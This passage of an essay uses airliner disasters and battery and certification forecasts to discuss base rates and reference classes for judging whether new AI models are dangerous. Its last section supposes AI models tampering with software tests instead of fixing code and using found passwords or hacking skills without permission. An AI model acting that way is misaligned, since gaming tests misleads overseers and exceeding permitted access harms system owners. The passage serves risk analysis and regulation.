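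The DC-10 is the best evidence among the four that people can predict this sort of failure. Before the type entered service, the manufacturer saw the door blow open and the floor collapse. Before the Paris crash, an engineer had predicted the accident in writing, and the near-disaster at Windsor had shown that the same failure could happen in flight.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, then do so again a few seconds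 after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A single fault must never be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had rated the activation "catastrophic".

The rating depended on pilots reacting correctly within about four seconds. Boeing tested unwanted activations in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that would cause them in practice, so the test pilots didn't face the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that would come with it. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) had already found that safety assessments did not adequately cover failures in how people and systems interact.

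People inside Boeing had some of the relevant facts. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, and key FAA engineers later said they had not known of the change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary, that Boeing either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or did too little about them.

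Approving the 737 MAX as a derivative probably mattered less than critics have suggested. The FAA certified the MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967, so the agency reviewed the parts that had changed and those affected by the changes. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the US transport secretary appointed after the crashes, says the experts the panel interviewed agreed that a new type certificate would not have produced a safer aircraft. The panel aimed to improve the process rather than find fault, and many of those it interviewed worked for Boeing or the FAA. But their reasoning is plausible, because MCAS was new to the 737 and was subject to review either way.

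Derivative status gave Boeing a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to older 737s, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive retraining. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Special Committee concluded that regulators should examine more closely how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

The MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX, which crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser pushed the nose down. Aerospace America (2019) notes that the order did not mention MCAS.

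### The forecast of 15 more crashes

In an analysis completed on December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the new instructions successfully. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

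Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, revealed the estimate a year later and said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. He argued that the FAA should have grounded the aircraft, because no certified airliner should have a system that will cause a crash. The FAA replied that the estimate had supported its decision to warn pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's.

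Fifteen crashes would be a low rate over the life of the fleet, even though the number sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. If each of the 4,800 aircraft made 50,000 flights in its life, the fleet would make 240 million flights, and fifteen crashes would be about 0.06 per million. That is less than the previous 737's total rate of fatal losses. On that estimate, the chance of another such crash in the roughly 77,000 departures between the end of 2018 and the grounding was about 1 in 200, so letting the MAX fly for a few more months while Boeing fixed the software would have been a fairly small risk.

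On March 10, 2019, three months after the estimate, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

The assumption about pilots was probably the main error. By the time of the grounding, bad sensor readings had wrongly triggered MCAS on three known flights. The Lion Air and Ethiopian flights crashed. On the third, the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew recovered with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew had the FAA's instructions and switched off the stabiliser's electric motor as directed, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

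If half of crews would have failed instead of 1%, and crashes rose in proportion, the FAA should have expected about 750 crashes rather than 15. That is about 3 per million flights, much closer to the 7 per million that occurred before the grounding. So the FAA may have been roughly right about how often the sensor would fail, but wrong by a factor of 50 or more about how often crews would fail to handle it. This is a rough reconstruction based on only three flights. But the FAA already had reason to doubt the 1% figure in December 2018, since one of the two crews that had faced the problem had crashed. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, so the forecast depended on how much those instructions would help, and nobody had tested this with ordinary crews facing all the alarms at once.

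When the MAX returned to service, MCAS compared readings from two sensors, could activate only once for each high reading, and could no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. The MAX's record since then looks normal.

### Which warnings came early enough

The table distinguishes between what someone knew, or could easily have checked, before passengers flew and what emerged later. Some of the most useful evidence appeared after release but before the last of the crashes described above. It came too late for the release decision but early enough to save lives.

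| Type | Available before release | Appeared in service, before the last crash | Visible only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Cabin pressure well above normal; no fatigue test of the cabin | Window corner failed in the 1953 test; engineer knew that earlier overloads might have flattered the result; Elba crash | Production cabins would last only about 1,000 flights |
| Electra | New engines and propellers; flutter tests only with sound mountings; stresses measured only on inner propellers | Buckled wing in a test dive; overstressed outer propellers; frequent hard landings; Texas crash | A hidden broken mount could let the propeller shake the wing off |
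| DC-10 | Door blew open and floor collapsed in a ground test; subcontractor's analysis of door failures | Windsor accident; Applegate memo; NTSB recommendations | Workers had not made the recorded modification to the Paris aircraft |
| 737 MAX | Reliance on one sensor; test pilot's slow response; engineer's question; late expansion of MCAS | Lion Air crash; previous crew's narrow escape; FAA estimate | The FAA's instructions would not save the Ethiopian crew |

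A regulator who knew everything in the "before release" column would have had a strong case for delaying the DC-10 and a good one for delaying the MAX. In both cases, the evidence showed how the failure of a particular part could endanger the aircraft. For the Comet and the Electra, the regulator would have known only that the design was new and that some tests were missing. Better tests could have exposed either flaw, but someone would have had to devise them first.

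A checklist based on this column can't be expected to pick out dangerous designs, because the four types were chosen for having failed. Investigators with legal powers and a strong motive to find warnings then searched the manufacturers' files. Sound designs also had novel features, worried engineers and failed tests, but nobody investigated those designs. The Boeing 787, for instance, had an electrical fire during flight tests and was later grounded over its batteries, yet nobody died in the battery incidents.

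An airliner that crashes several times early in service can still turn out to have an ordinary or good safety record. The Airbus A320 was the first generation 4 jet, in which computers relay the pilots' commands. One crashed at an air show within three months of the type entering service, and two more had crashed by early 1992. Many people suspected the computers, but the original A320 family went on to have one of the lower accident rates in Boeing's table. Four Boeing 727s crashed in less than six months in 1965 and 1966. Investigators mostly blamed the pilots for descending too fast, and the 727's lifetime safety record is ordinary for its generation.

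The value of a warning depends on how often it also occurs in sound designs. Suppose that 4 of 40 new types are dangerous, and that engineers wrote worried memos about all four. If they also wrote such memos about 30 of the 36 sound types, a memo raises the chance that a type is dangerous only from 10% to 12%. If they wrote them about just 6 of the sound types, it raises the chance to 40%. Investigators can't tell which case is closer to the truth without reading the test reports and internal memos for a sample of ordinary airliners, and they rarely have a reason to ask for them.

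## How often certification forecasts have been wrong

Engineers' memos and failed tests are warnings, but they rarely include estimates of how often something will go wrong. Safety assessments include such estimates, but few people have compared them with what happened later. In one of the clearest comparisons, the Boeing 787's batteries failed more than a hundred times as often as Boeing had forecast.

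### How a safety assessment produces a number

The analysis starts with the aircraft's functions, such as steering, braking and supplying electricity. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate how badly each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. In an NTSB example, a broken linkage jams an elevator, the surface that tips an aircraft's nose up or down. The broken linkage is dangerous only if the jam makes the aircraft hard to fly or land.

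Each severity rating has a ceiling on how often the failure may happen. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), a report on one of the 787 battery failures, gives the scale that applied to the 787:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
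| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the combined service lives of all aircraft of that type.

Engineers then estimate whether the design stays below each ceiling. They use fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analyses, which trace what would happen if a single component failed. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions, such as whether failures are independent. Suppose that a battery fire requires both a faulty charger and a stuck cut-off switch, and that each occurs once in 100,000 hours. If the two are independent, they will coincide about once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough.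 But if a power surge can cause both, and surges happen once in a million hours, fires will be a thousand times more frequent than the rules permit.

The NTSB's 2006 study found that safety assessments left out some important failures. Structures such as wings fall under separate rules, which mostly require a certain strength rather than a low probability of failure. For example, a structure must normally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. This causes problems when a part belongs to both a structure and a system. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific after the threads failed in a nut that helped control the angle of its horizontal stabiliser. The FAA regarded the nut as structure, so the manufacturer never had to assess how its failure would affect the whole aircraft.

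Safety assessments didn't have to cover human error either. Test pilots tried out the controls, but the most rigorous trials came after engineers had finished most of the safety assessments and settled the design. In November 2001 an American Airlines A300-600 lost its tail fin over New York after the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth. At high speed, a small pedal movement produced a large response, and no certification rule limited the pedals' sensitivity. Investigators found seven cases, including this one, in which pilots had put very high loads on the fins of A300-600s and the similar A310, although Airbus said that pilots never needed to swing the rudder from one extreme to the other.

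The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already pioneered methods for estimating human error in power plant control rooms, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA's guidance cover both human error and structural failures. The same weakness appeared later in the 737 MAX, whose hazard rating for MCAS relied on pilots reacting quickly.

### The 787 battery

The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. One is the main battery and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. When Boeing proposed them, no large airliner had such batteries permanently installed, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions for them. One required the design to rule out any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

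Boeing rated battery smoke without fire as hazardous and smoke with fire as catastrophic. It forecast that a cell would vent (burst open and release its contents) about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The pilots landed at Takamatsu, where four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries while evacuating. Regulators grounded the 787 fleet, which had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. In January 2014, after Boeing had modified the batteries and the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, a cell vented in a third 787, parked at Narita airport near Tokyo.

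The size of the error depends on whether one stops counting at the grounding or includes the third failure:

| | Up to the grounding | Including the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Battery failures | 2 | 3 |
| Flight hours | 52,000 | 250,000 |
| Failures expected from the forecast | 0.0052 | 0.025 |
| Observed rate | 1 in 26,000 hours | 1 in 83,000 hours |
| Observed rate divided by forecast rate | 385 | 120 |
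| 95% range for that ratio | 47 to 1,400 | 25 to 350 |

If the forecast had been right, the chance of two or more failures in the first 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The second ratio is lower partly because it includes flights with the modified battery. That battery failed once in roughly 200,000 hours, which is still 50 times the forecast rate. However, a single failure is weak evidence of the exact rate.

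The forecast for fire looks even less accurate. The permitted rate was one fire in a billion flight hours, but the battery in Boston caught fire before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. At the permitted rate, the chance of a fire that early was only about 1 in 19,000.

### Why the battery forecast failed

Boeing based its estimated failure rate on the wrong reference class. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. The company estimated the rate from this record using a standard formula and, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board, a confidence level of 60%. Roughly, this means that if the true rate had equaled the estimate, there would still have been a 40% chance of seeing no failures.

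This method can easily produce a very low rate. If each of the 14,000 cells had run for one year, they would have run for 123 million hours in total. The formula divides 0.92 by that total, which gives one failure per 134 million hours for each cell. A 787 has 16 cells, so one of them would vent about once in 8 million hours. The one-year figure is invented, but the result is close to Boeing's forecast.

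A more cautious confidence level of 95% would have raised the predicted rate only about threefold, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of 100 or more. The larger problem was the assumption that a cell would fail as rarely in an airliner as in industrial equipment. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used. Cells in an aircraft, for instance, go through repeated changes of altitude. All three failures happened in January, and the Japanese investigators suspected, but could not confirm, that charging cold cells had left deposits of lithium metal inside them.

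Boeing also misjudged what would happen after a cell failed. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell released smoke and its neighbours warmed up, but none of them vented. From this test and the industrial record, Boeing concluded that internal short circuits would affect only one cell and could not start a fire. It therefore left them out of the certification tests, and the FAA approved the plan.

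After the failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB (2014) described two of these tests in a letter to the FAA, and the Japanese investigators ran three more. In an installed battery, a wire connects the case to the aircraft's electrical ground, but the 2006 test had omitted this wire.

| Test | Ground wire | Starting temperature | Did other cells fail? |
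|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Similar to the equipment bay in flight | No |
| NTSB | Yes | 52–57°F | No |
| NTSB | No | 158°F | Yes, all of them |
| Japan | No | 86°F | No |
| Japan | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | 158°F | Yes |

The failure spread in both tests at 158°F, the battery's maximum operating temperature. At 86°F, it spread only with the ground wire connected, which let a large current flow and produce electrical arcs between a cell and the battery case. In the NTSB's cool test, the failure didn't spread even with the wire, although it did in Boston at a similar temperature. So heat and wiring both seem to matter, and chance probably does too. One mild test on an unfinished battery could not rule out a fire. GS Yuasa, Boeing and Thales, the contractor between them, said there had been other nail tests, but investigators could not obtain any records of them.

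The companies had seen warning signs before Boeing completed the safety assessment in September 2009. A development battery caught fire at another supplier in November 2006, and a cell vented during a test of the electrical system in July 2009. The companies suspected an internal short circuit in both cases. Unusual charging or discharging probably contributed, so they had some reason to think their redesigns had solved the problem. But a forecast of one in 10 million hours was still remarkably confident two months after a cell had vented.

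The modified battery had better insulation between its cells, and Boeing put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. When the third battery failed, only one cell vented, and the enclosure expelled the leaking fluid overboard. The enclosure was a sensible response to a bad forecast because it protects the aircraft even if nobody knows how often cells will fail.

### The 55 accidents in the NTSB study

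One wrong forecast doesn't show how often forecasts are wrong. The NTSB came close to studying that question in 2006. Its staff searched worldwide accident records from recent decades for cases tied to the aircraft itself, and sorted 55 entries by the part that failed:

| What failed | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 14 | Cargo doors, engine mountings |
| Flight and ground controls | 10 | Unwanted rudder movement |
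| Engines and propellers | 9 | Thrust reversers that deployed in flight |
| Protection against icing | 8 | Ice on the wings |
| Engine containment | 6 | Broken fans and discs |
| Fuel tanks | 6 | Explosions |
| Fire detection or suppression | 2 | Cargo fire |

The NTSB considered a statistical study of how certification contributed to these accidents but dropped the idea because many of the investigations had not routinely collected information about certification. Instead, it examined four accidents with extensive records: USAir 427, TWA 800, and the Alaska and American crashes described above.

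These four accidents were 17% of the 24 fatal accidents that US airlines had from 1994 to 2001, excluding the September 11 attacks, but they caused 61% of the deaths (715 of 1,166). The NTSB chose them because they raised questions about certification, so they can't show how often certification fails. They do suggest that the failure of a critical part on a large airliner can kill many more people than a typical fatal accident.

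The NTSB still judged the certification process sound, and credited it with helping to produce one of the safest periods in commercial aviation history. That verdict is reasonable, because even if a process prevents most design-related crashes, the few it misses can still cause most of the remaining deaths.

All four accidents involved designs that had been in service for decades, and the longer list shows a similar pattern. Removing a duplicate entry for the Alaska crash, a group of undated 737 incidents and a bombing from its 55 entries leaves 52 to sort by the age of the design. A few dates also need correcting. For example, the list dates a 1990 Air India 747 accident to 1970, which would wrongly make it an early failure. The table below counts age from the year the original version of each design entered service.

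| Age of the design | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 5 | Two Electras, three DC-10s |
| 3 to 10 years | 8 | DC-10 engine separation in 1979, 767 thrust reverser in 1991 |
| Over 10 years | 39 | 737 rudder, 747 fuel tank |

Counting each derivative from its own first year would make some of the later cases younger. The MD-11, for example, descends from the DC-10, but it was in its own eighth year when one crashed off Nova Scotia after an electrical fire.

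Three quarters of the entries come from designs more than ten years old. Most types do most of their flying later in life, so this doesn't mean that designs become more dangerous with age. For example, less than 4% of the 737 MAX's departures to date came before its grounding. If the risk per flight were constant, only a small share of accidents would occur in the first three years, so five out of 52 may be high. But those five came from only two designs, and the list is not a random sample.

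During the 737's original certification in 1965, Boeing made two claims about the rudder that later proved false in some conditions. FAA staff had questioned whether a rudder with a single actuator had enough backup. Boeing replied that the valve controlling it would still work if one of its two sliding parts jammed. It also calculated that the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aircraft, could overcome the rudder at any angle. In fact, a jam could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command, and below 187 knots with the flaps slightly extended, the ailerons were too weak to stop the resulting roll. The NTSB blamed this fault for crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people. Testing did not expose the aileron problem until 1995, 30 years after Boeing's claims, and the FAA ordered a new rudder system in 2002.

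The 747 had been in service for 26 years when fuel vapour exploded in the centre tank of TWA 800, killing all 230 people on board. During the investigation, Boeing supplied a risk analysis of such explosions, and NASA reviewed it. The NTSB concluded that fault trees and similar methods should not be the only evidence that a fuel tank is safe, because the data behind them could be unrealistic. A regulator would have had almost no chance of spotting either the 737 defect or the 747 defect from the accident record of each aircraft's first few years.

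### A base rate for early disasters

The share of new aircraft types that suffer a disaster early in service because of their design is more useful for a decision on release day. Boeing's accident statistics cover 44 types or families of jet. Adding the Comet, which had its crashes before those statistics begin, brings the total to about 45.

| Definition | Types that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
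| Strict: one design flaw destroyed at least two aircraft, with deaths, within two years of entering service | Comet, 737 MAX | 2 of 45, or 4% |
| Loose: a design flaw caused a fatal crash, a near-disaster or a grounding within three years | Those two, DC-10, 787 | 4 of 45, or 9% |
| Very loose: also includes types with several early crashes that investigators did not mainly blame on the design | Those four, 727, A320 | 6 of 45, or 13% |

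The strict definition best fits the idea of a dangerous outlier, because both aircraft types it includes crashed far more than ten times as often as their peers before regulators grounded them. The loose definition includes the DC-10, whose lifetime accident rate was ordinary, and the 787, whose battery failures killed nobody.

With only two cases, the strict base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, and the loose one from 2% to 21%. The loose count is probably too low, because near-disasters get less attention than crashes and some flawed types may have avoided trouble by luck until someone fixed them.

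The result also depends on what counts as a new type. Boeing lists the MAX separately from earlier 737s. If all 737s counted as one type, the MAX would drop out of the strict count, because the first 737 did not have this problem. Counting every minor derivative might double the total and halve the share. The Electra is missing because Boeing's figures cover only jets. Including it would mean including other turboprop airliners as well. If there were 25 turboprop types in all, the strict share would be 3 in 70, still about 4%.

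The 4% base rate also combines designs from very different times. Regulators changed the rules after the Comet, the Electra and the DC-10, which should have made the same failures less likely in later aircraft. But manufacturers kept adding new technology, and the two strict cases entered service 65 years apart. There are too few cases to tell whether the risk has fallen.

### Why there is no failure rate for the forecasts themselves

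The base rate is for aircraft types. Nobody has the data to calculate what share of the individual forecasts in safety assessments are wrong. As with engineers' warnings, investigators look up the forecasts after a disaster, but nobody records a success when a part works for 30 years.

Gaps in the records have made wrong forecasts harder to correct. As of 2006, the rules did not explicitly require the FAA to keep the results of safety assessments in its project files for later analysis. The FAA kept its papers on difficult certification issues only if the local office's manager chose to. According to the NTSB, an FAA study in 2002 had also found no reliable process for checking the assumptions in safety assessments against experience in service. The NTSB recommended keeping the assessments with their supporting evidence and reviewing them throughout an aircraft's life.

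Even with better records, forecasts of the rarest failures could not be checked, because a rate of one in a billion hours is too low to verify by experience. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours. Even if a catastrophic failure were ten times as likely as the rules permit, the fleet would have a 41% chance of never experiencing one. When a failure happens early, the manufacturer usually changes the design, as Boeing did with the 787, so the original forecast can't be tested any further.

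Forecasts of less serious failures are much easier to check. If a fleet flies a million hours a year, a failure with a forecast rate of one in 100,000 hours should happen about ten times a year. If it happened 300 times, the manufacturer would know within months that its data or reasoning was wrong. A regulator could collect many such comparisons to learn which manufacturers and methods tend to be overconfident. Bad results on common failures would be a strong reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion forecasts too, but good results wouldn't prove those forecasts right, since they depend more on whether anyone has thought of every way the aircraft could fail.

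## Which earlier cases a new model should be compared with

A regulator that can't rely on the forecasts in a safety assessment can look at how similar designs turned out. On the strict definition above, about 4% of new jet types had a disaster soon after entering service. But a new airliner is also a derivative or a fresh design, a short-haul or a long-haul jet, a Boeing or an Airbus, and each of those groups has its own rate of early disasters. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem, and it applies to AI models too.

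### One case, several base rates

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with Alfred, who is at a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 people in the crowd paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the Scouts.

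The common rule of thumb of using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics doesn't help here, because the narrowest group contains only Alfred. A new AI model usually presents the same problem, since no earlier model fits a detailed enough description of it.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects the main rival definitions of probability, not only the frequency definition, as many people believe. Someone who thinks of a probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies make a belief about Alfred reasonable. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional. There is one probability that Alfred sneaked in given that he is Canadian and another given that he is a Scout, and neither is the "true" one. A regulator still has to choose which probability to act on, and Hájek accepts that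 his answer doesn't settle this.

The problem is easier for people who make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert imagine a hospital with two statistical models that predict which patients will need to come back. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but they disagree about many individuals. The hospital can take the patients whom one model rates as much likelier to return than the other does, and count how many return. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and the hospital can use the count to correct it. An AI developer could do this for frequent failures such as deleting files, but not for dangerous outliers, because there are so few of them.

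### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

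Kahneman called the original guesses the "inside view", because they came from thinking about the details of the project. The expert's second answer was an "outside view", based on how similar projects had gone. Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how widely their results varied, and places the new project within that range. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

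Forecasting from similar past projects works fairly well for costs. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting* and found that the method usually beat conventional estimates, provided that the past projects were similar enough. One of those papers, on 52 projects, found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but also less reliable, because fewer projects were left to learn from. Another, on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A regulator that compared every new AI model with the most dangerous earlier ones would similarly stop some safe models along with the dangerous ones.

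Predicting dangerous outliers is harder than predicting costs. Every finished railway has a final cost, so 20 railways are enough for a rough average. But if 5% of AI models were dangerous outliers, a group of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing none. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology.

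### How surprising were the two MAX crashes?

How suspicious the 737 MAX's early record looks depends heavily on the reference class. When the FAA grounded the plane in March 2019, the safety analyst Todd Curtis estimated that it had made fewer than half a million flights, according to the Seattle Times' *737 MAX crashes make it the most troubled airliner debut* (2019). The true number was probably about 281,000, the estimate given earlier for the end of 2020, since the MAX barely flew in between.

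The table shows how likely two or more fatal losses would have been if the MAX had been exactly as safe as the aircraft in the first column, assuming that accidents occur independently.

| Compared with | Fatal hull losses per million departures | Chance in 500,000 flights | Chance in 281,000 flights | Chance that it happens to at least one of 30 types (281,000 flights each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
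| 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 | 0.08% | 0.025% | 0.7% |
| All jets since 1959 | 0.52 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 25% |
| DC-10 | 1.28 | 13.5% | 5.1% | 79% |

A plane as safe as the MAX's direct predecessor would have had a 1 in 4,000 chance of starting as badly as the MAX did, compared with about 1 in 20 for a plane as safe as the DC-10. The predecessor is the better comparison because it did the same work in the same years, while most of the DC-10's record comes from a time when flying was much more dangerous.

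People did this calculation only because the MAX had crashed twice, so the last column gives the chance that at least one of the roughly 30 types in Boeing's table would start this badly. That chance is 25% if they were all as safe as the average jet since 1959, but still under 1% if they were all as safe as the MAX's predecessor.

We can also treat the Lion Air crash as the reason for suspicion and count only the flights and crashes after it. The fleet made perhaps 130,000 flights between the two crashes. The chance of another fatal loss during those flights was about 1% at the predecessor's rate and 6.5% at the all-type average. This is weaker evidence than 1 in 4,000, but we don't have to correct it for having picked the worst type.

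Curtis thought it was far too soon to call the 737 MAX unusually dangerous, because it had made only a fraction of the flights needed to establish a pattern. He put its rate of fatal crashes at about 14 times that of the 737 series as a whole, which includes aircraft from the 1960s. Compared with its immediate predecessor alone, the MAX's rate was about 50 times as high if it had made half a million flights, and 89 times as high if it had made only 281,000.

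Two crashes can't establish a precise rate, and the 95% range runs from 0.9 to 26 fatal losses per million flights. But even 0.9 is more than ten times the predecessor's rate, so there was already good reason to suspect a dangerous outlier. The FAA also had evidence that the two flights had behaved very similarly, which suggested a shared cause.

### Why airliners are usually predictable

None of this evidence existed when the MAX entered service. A regulator going by its predecessor's record would have expected one fatal loss in about 12 million flights. Predictions like this usually work well for airliners, for reasons that the sociologist John Downer argues have little to do with testing.

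*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show directly that a system meets this limit, a manufacturer would have to run it for about 114,000 years. Engineers instead test the parts and combine the results, usually by assuming that the parts fail independently. Failures are rarely completely independent. For example, birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

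The tests also have to match real flying in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure what all of those ways are. The FAA tests engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, but experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and at what speed. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes a dispute over whether 200 knots is the most damaging speed, since airliners may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. Small errors of this kind can invalidate a forecast of one failure in a billion hours, though they hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in 1,000 hours.

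Most modern airliners have been about as reliable as their manufacturers calculated. Downer argues that this is because regulators in practice rely on the service records of earlier aircraft. They check that the changes in a new design won't make it worse, then assume that it will perform about as well as the last one. This works because manufacturers change so little at a time. They put computerised flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Lessons from a crash also stay useful because the next design is so similar.

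The 787's battery fits this explanation, because it had no predecessor in airline service and Boeing's forecast for it failed badly.

Downer's example is Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, a rate Downer considers at least ten times worse than that of conventional jets. This gives the argument some support, but one crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft with the average loss rate for all jets would have a 2.6% chance of a fatal loss in so few flights.

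### Derivatives that did worse

If Downer is right, derivatives should seldom be much more dangerous than the aircraft they come from. Boeing's fatal loss rates let us compare nine of them with their parents. (The rate for early 747s comes from the edition covering the years to 2020.)

| Derivative | Fatal hull losses per million departures | Parent | Parent's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-80/-90 | 0.32 | DC-9 | 0.77 |
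| 737-300 to -500 | 0.27 | 737-100/-200 | 0.87 |
| F-100/F-70 | 0.42 | F-28 | 2.31 |
| 747-400 | 0.64 | Early 747s | 1.46 |
| A300-600 | 0.52 | A300 | 0.63 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 | 737-300 to -500 | 0.27 |
| A320neo family | 0.04 | A320 family | 0.07 |
| MD-11 | 1.86 | DC-10 | 1.28 |
| 737 MAX | 0.27 | 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 |

Seven of the nine had better safety records than their parent models, partly because flying became safer overall. The MD-11's record was somewhat worse, and freight work may explain some of the difference. The MAX's record was over three times worse across its whole time in service, and far worse than that before the grounding.

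New designs have not done noticeably worse than derivatives. The original A320 family has a fatal loss rate of 0.07, the 777 about 0.12 and Embraer's regional jets 0.03, while the 787 has no losses in Boeing's figures. Downer would probably reply that these aircraft were new only in a limited sense, because they used technology already tried in military aircraft. That is fair, but it makes the argument less useful to a regulator. If both the A320 and the MAX count as small changes, a regulator can't use a design's similarity to earlier ones to predict which of the two will crash.

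Downer partly concedes this in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, noting that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification" and attributing the MAX crashes to avoidable shortcomings in the design.

A predecessor's record is good evidence about the parts that stay the same. The predecessor of the Boeing 737 MAX has made over 140 million flights, which are excellent evidence about the parts the two aircraft share. But they are no evidence about MCAS, a flight-control system on the MAX, because the predecessor didn't have it.

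### Four ways to group AI models

The most natural comparison for a new AI model is its predecessor. The two usually have the same developer, similar training and many of the same users. OpenAI has tested how well a predecessor's rate of misbehaviour forecasts the next model's, and the EU's Code of Practice allows comparison with an earlier model accepted as safe. But a predecessor's record gives no information about new abilities, just as the earlier 737's record gave none about MCAS. For example, years of safe use of OpenAI's earlier models would not show how often Astra would use its new hacking skills without permission, or how often criminals would ask it to hack for them.

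Comparing a new model with equally capable rivals fills some of that gap. If, six months ago, another company released a model that was equally skilled at hacking, there is already some evidence of how people use one. However, two models that can do the same things may differ greatly in what they tend to do. One might ask before using a password it finds on a server, while the other logs in without asking. The first model to reach a new level of capability has no such rivals, and regulators may worry about that release most.

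Grouping models by training method could expose a difference in propensity. Suppose several companies reward their models for passing software tests, and the models learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the software. A new model trained in the same way would be suspect even if its predecessor had behaved well. But companies keep much of their training secret, so outsiders may not know which models belong together. The comparison would also miss a one-off mistake in the new model's training, such as a bug in the program that assigns rewards, because other models trained by the same general method wouldn't share it.

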